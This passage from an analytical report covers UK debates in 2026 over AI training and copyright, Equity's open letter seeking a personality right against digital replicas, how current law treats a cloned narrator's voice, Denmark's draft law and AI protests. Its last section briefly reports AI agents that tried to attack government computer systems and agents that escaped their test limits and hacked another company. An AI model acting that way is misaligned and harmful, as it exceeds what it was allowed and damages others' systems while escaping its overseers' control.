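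Campaigners could still use the remark. A Cabinet member was now treating unlicensed training of frontier AI models as plainly unlawful, which went further than the government's reply to the Lords in May. A publisher could quote him to any AI company that claimed to be covered by an existing copyright exception, although a court would give the quotation little weight.

His conclusion was less welcome because, without an AI bill, peers would need another suitable bill to force votes on disclosure. Baroness Kidron had been able to do so in 2025 because a data bill was already before Parliament. Narayan's argument also did not address systems trained in America and sold in Britain. And if copyright does keep frontier training out of Britain, technology companies can cite that as a reason to weaken it.

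### Equity's letter and its signatures

Equity was asking for a personality right before the government promised to consult on one. Delegates at its 2025 conference voted to campaign for a "regime of personality rights", according to Morning Star's *Creatives need a 'regime of personality rights' to protect them against AI*. That December, Baroness Twycross (2025) said in the written answer *Arts* that the government understood why performers wanted control over their voice and likeness. She added that intervention would need "careful consideration".

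On 30 September 2026 Nandy promised the Labour conference that she would "tackle abusive and non-consensual images". Equity replied the same day that she should do so through personality rights. On 30 November the union publicised an open letter to her. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) reported that Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen had also signed. Other signatories included Brian Cox, Olivia Colman, Emma Thompson and Stephen Fry.

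Reported signature counts ranged from "more than two dozen" to over 6,000, mostly because the reports counted different things. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) attributed the lowest figure to *The Guardian*, which was presumably counting only the well-known names. Equity said that more than 5,000 of its members had signed. *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes* (Bryant, 2026) put the total at more than 6,000 on the evening of 30 November, after a day of publicity.

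The letter's page on the petition site Megaphone UK, *Protect Performers*, recorded 500 signatures at 5.22 p.m. on 23 November, 1,000 fourteen minutes later and 5,000 by the morning of 25 November. A jump like that usually follows an email to a large mailing list, so most of the first 5,000 signatories were probably Equity members, though the letter was also open to the union's "supporters".

The letter argues that digital replicas undermine performers' livelihoods, include "abusive sexualised videos of women", and in some cases imitate politicians in order to harm democracy. Together, these complaints gave the public and MPs a reason to support what might otherwise have looked like a pay claim by film stars.

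It also carries a risk for ordinary performers, because the letter mostly asks for protection against "malicious" replicas. A company that clones a narrator's voice to avoid paying her is usually not acting out of malice. Ministers could pass a strict law against sexual and political fakes, describe it as an answer to the letter and give the narrator no new protection. Nandy's conference promise was about abuse, and her department replied to the letter that it wanted to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation".

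### A cloned voice under present law

The letter's claim that there are "no protections in place" against digital replicas isn't quite true. It is already a crime in Britain to create or share fake intimate images of someone without permission, and performers can bring several kinds of civil claim. But those claims were designed for other purposes and leave large gaps.

Suppose a company uses an audiobook to build a synthetic copy of the narrator's voice, then sells the copy to a supermarket, which uses it in a radio advert. She never agreed to this, and the supermarket used to hire voice-over artists like her.

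**Passing off** protects a trader's reputation against misleading imitation. The artist would have to show that she has a reputation in her trade, that the advert leads people to think she took part or approved, and that this harms her. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case after a radio station altered a photograph to make him appear to be listening to the station. Stephen Fry might win a case over a clone of his voice, because listeners know who he is. Most people who hear our narrator every night couldn't name her. She might do better by showing that producers and casting agents recognise her voice, but the supermarket could defeat even that claim by announcing that the voice is artificial.

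**Performers' rights** let her stop people from copying recordings of her performances without consent. Reading a book aloud counts as a performance. If the company copied the audiobook onto a computer in Britain to build the clone, it probably infringed her rights, unless she had transferred them to the publisher. But the finished advert contains none of her recording. The clone speaks new words in newly generated sound, which the law on copying recordings doesn't cover, just as it doesn't cover a human impressionist. If the company built the clone in America, she has the same problem as Getty.

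John Enser, another lawyer at CMS, said that performers have "no direct protections" against replicas, but that anyone who makes one from an actor's voice has probably infringed somebody's rights. Those rights may belong to a film studio, which may not object to the replica.

**Data protection** may be her best claim. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, so the company needs a lawful reason to use it and must normally tell her. She can object, ask the company to delete the data, complain to the Information Commissioner or sue for her losses and distress. She doesn't need to be famous, and it doesn't matter whether her publisher owns the recording. But the company may argue that the finished voice model no longer contains her data. The regulator may also be unable to act against the company in practice.

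None of these claims helps her much if she once signed a broad contract. In 2025 the Scottish voice-over artist Gayanne Potter objected when the train operator ScotRail used an AI announcer based on recordings she had made for a speech-software company. The company replied that it had a contract with her for the use of her voice. Potter complained that she had never expected her voice to be used for train announcements.

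### The same voice under Equity's proposal

Equity wants a new law covering a person's physical appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. According to Inquisitr, professional performers would have a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods. Anyone could object to unauthorised replicas of themselves and to false claims that they had said or made something.

The narrator would only have to show that the advert contained a recognisable digital replica of her voice and that she had not agreed to it. Her fame, the listeners' beliefs and where the company built the clone would no longer matter, provided the law applied to anyone who used a replica in Britain. The supermarket would therefore have a reason to ask the company for proof of her consent before broadcasting the advert.

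People can be made to sign away a property right. A publisher could refuse to hire an audiobook narrator unless she licensed her voice for every future book, just as clients now demand copyright from illustrators. Equity's reference to agreed uses and periods suggests that it wants limits on such deals. The strongest limit would make blanket licences invalid, so that she could license her voice for a series of six novels but not for everything the publisher might ever record. The offer that film and television producers made to the union already requires consent for each project, but narrators who work for audiobook companies get nothing from it.

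Equity would also have to decide who counts as a professional performer. A teacher with two million followers for her comic videos earns money from her voice and face but may never have joined a union or appeared in a play. If she had only the right to object, she could stop a company from using a replica of her but might struggle to claim the fee an actor would get. It would be simpler to give everyone the same right and let the courts award more to people who lose more.

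The letter does not specify how long the right should last. It should fairly obviously cover the narrator's lifetime, but her family may also want a say after her death. A long right would let them refuse an advert she would have hated, but it would also let them license her voice for decades, in competition with living narrators who need the work. Performers as a group might be better off with a right that lasts only a short time after death, or with one that lets families refuse replicas but not sell them.

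A court could order the supermarket to stop using the clone and to pay what a licence would have cost. If that is only £500, few artists would sue, and the supermarket might see little reason to get a licence first. A fixed minimum sum would help, as would a cheap procedure like the small claims track that copyright owners can use for claims of up to £10,000. She would also want the supermarket to delete the clone. Equity had asked film and television producers for safeguards on deleting replicas and failed to get them, so a legal rule would fill that gap.

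A personality right would need exceptions like those in copyright law, which already lets people use works fairly without permission for purposes such as news reporting, quotation and parody. A news programme has to be able to play part of a fake video of a politician to explain that it is fake. Satirists should be able to show an obviously artificial prime minister dancing. Biography is harder, because a documentary-maker might want to use a clone of a dead actor's voice to read her letters, which could mislead viewers unless the film told them what they were hearing. A drama with a replica in the leading role is more like ordinary casting and should probably need permission.

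### Denmark's version

In 2025 the Danish government published a draft amendment to its copyright act that would forbid anyone to publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without consent. The protection would cover everyone and last until 50 years after death. Satire, parody and social criticism would be exempt, unless they were seriously harmful misinformation. People could demand the removal of an imitation and claim compensation under Denmark's ordinary rules.

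The Danish approach better suits the abuse that Nandy has promised to tackle. A student with a fake video of herself online needs it taken down quickly and has no interest in licensing her likeness. The narrator would benefit too, because the supermarket published the advert. But the Danish draft concerns publication, and a performer can lose work to a replica that is never published. Advertising agencies often pay a voice-over artist to record a rough version of an advert for the client to hear. If an agency used a clone of her voice instead, she would lose the fee and the Danish rule might not apply. Equity's licensable right could cover such private uses if Parliament worded it broadly enough.

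### Objections from free speech

A wider right could restrict more lawful speech. Mannerisms and movement are the most doubtful part of Equity's list, because many actors pause before a punchline or walk with a swagger, and comedians make a living from copying them. Andres Guadamuz had warned peers that protecting artistic style could give people monopolies over techniques, and a right over a way of moving raises much the same problem. The law could avoid most of this problem by protecting mannerisms only when they form part of a realistic digital replica of one identifiable person. Human impressionists would then be unaffected, but performers would have no claim over a synthetic actor that combined a little from each of them.

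Equity's letter includes politicians among the people who need protection, but they also have reasons to misuse that protection. A minister could threaten to sue over a satirical video, or claim that a genuine recording is an unauthorised replica to get a website to remove it. The law could include clear exceptions for satire and news reporting, but these would be defences, and an amateur satirist may delete a video rather than pay a lawyer to rely on one. Parliament could reduce the problem by making politicians prove that a video would mislead a reasonable viewer, or by leaving political fakes to election law.

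If online platforms can be sued for replicas that they fail to remove, they also have a strong incentive to delete anything that somebody complains about. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, has made this objection to the NO FAKES Act, the American bill on digital replicas. Penalties for false complaints and a quick way to restore lawful videos would help, although topical jokes lose most of their value if they are offline for even a few days.

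These objections support a narrow right with good exceptions more than no right at all. Requiring a supermarket to pay a narrator for using her voice would not restrict anyone's freedom of speech. It would make sense for ministers to begin with commercial uses, where a right is easiest to justify and present law works worst. But the public campaign emphasised malicious fakes, which was pushing ministers towards the cases where free speech matters most.

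### The rally of 21 November and the march of 5 December

The groups that had marched together in February held separate events at the end of the year. PauseAI's rally on 21 November was its largest so far, and Mills reported that it called for a moratorium on advanced AI until there were democratic controls and externally verifiable safety measures. On 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a second March Against the Machines from the BBC's Broadcasting House to Downing Street. Hundreds of people followed giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

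Mills put attendance at around 1,000 for the rally and in the hundreds for the march. Both figures are rough, and the first may have come from PauseAI. If they are about right, the rally, which had the narrower demand, drew more people. Some of February's marchers had disliked protesting alongside people whose fears they thought exaggerated or trivial, and with separate events they didn't have to.

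The December marchers wanted immediate state controls on the expansion of AI and data centres. In its invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug complained of "the theft of copyright to create large language models", along with misinformation, surveillance and damage to the environment. The group asked the government to listen to the public and regulate AI, but did not ask for licences, a personality right or a duty to disclose training data.

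People who signed up could choose to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. There was no bloc for creative workers to march over their own grievances. The form listed "Art / Craft / Music", alongside fundraising and outreach, as a way of helping the campaign, so artists were apparently welcome to make the giant heads. Mills named two participants, the activist Daze Aghaji and Duncan McCann of the Good Law Project, which brings legal cases over public issues. Neither represented a creators' union, though members of such unions may well have joined the trade union bloc.

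Equity's signature drive and the march took place within two weeks of each other but were almost entirely unconnected. More than 5,000 people signed the union's letter in a few days. Even a tenth of them would have made the march much larger, but Equity had a specific request for one minister and little to gain from attaching it to a protest about data centres.

### Whether fear of extinction helped the artists

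Public alarm about AI rose sharply in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the technology could cause human extinction. There were also reports that AI agents had tried to attack government computer systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. In Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, Ginnia Cheng described how Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put her degree on hold to campaign, helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation. Cheng presented artists as part of the same resistance, but she opened with Rehman's fear that everyone might die within two years and mentioned unlicensed use later, in a list of AI's hidden harms.

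Ministers seem to have had similar priorities. Burnham promised the Labour conference that when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, he would put AI "centre stage" and develop a global code on its benefits and risks. Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Commons business committee that the safety and security of the British people was the government's "overriding priority". His letter did not mention creators, although the committee had asked about AI regulation in general. Onwurah's AI questions to him were about agents that had escaped their test limits and hacked another company.

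In October, Narayan complained about too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). An illustrator's complaint doesn't fit on this scale, because she may be optimistic or pessimistic about AI and still want to be asked before a company copies her work.

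Burnham's reorganisation is a better explanation for the delays than fear of extinction, since it closed one of the departments responsible just as the work was due. The digital-replica consultation was due in the summer, before Coxon resigned in September, so that fear did not cause the delays. It may have made catching up harder, because the same few ministers and advisers had to deal with rogue AI agents, but there is no direct evidence of this.

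It doesn't seem to have brought artists much new support either. Edward Phelan's petition on training data was open throughout September and most of October, when AI was constantly in the news, including warnings that it might kill people. But the petition gained signatures only about half as fast as in early summer, when illustrators and their organisations were promoting it.

The most likely benefit would come later and indirectly. If public pressure forces Burnham to introduce an AI bill after all, peers could try to add a disclosure duty or a personality right. The drafters could prevent this by limiting the bill to the most dangerous systems. Even then, a regulator with the power to inspect how companies train those systems would see records that creators have been requesting since 2024.
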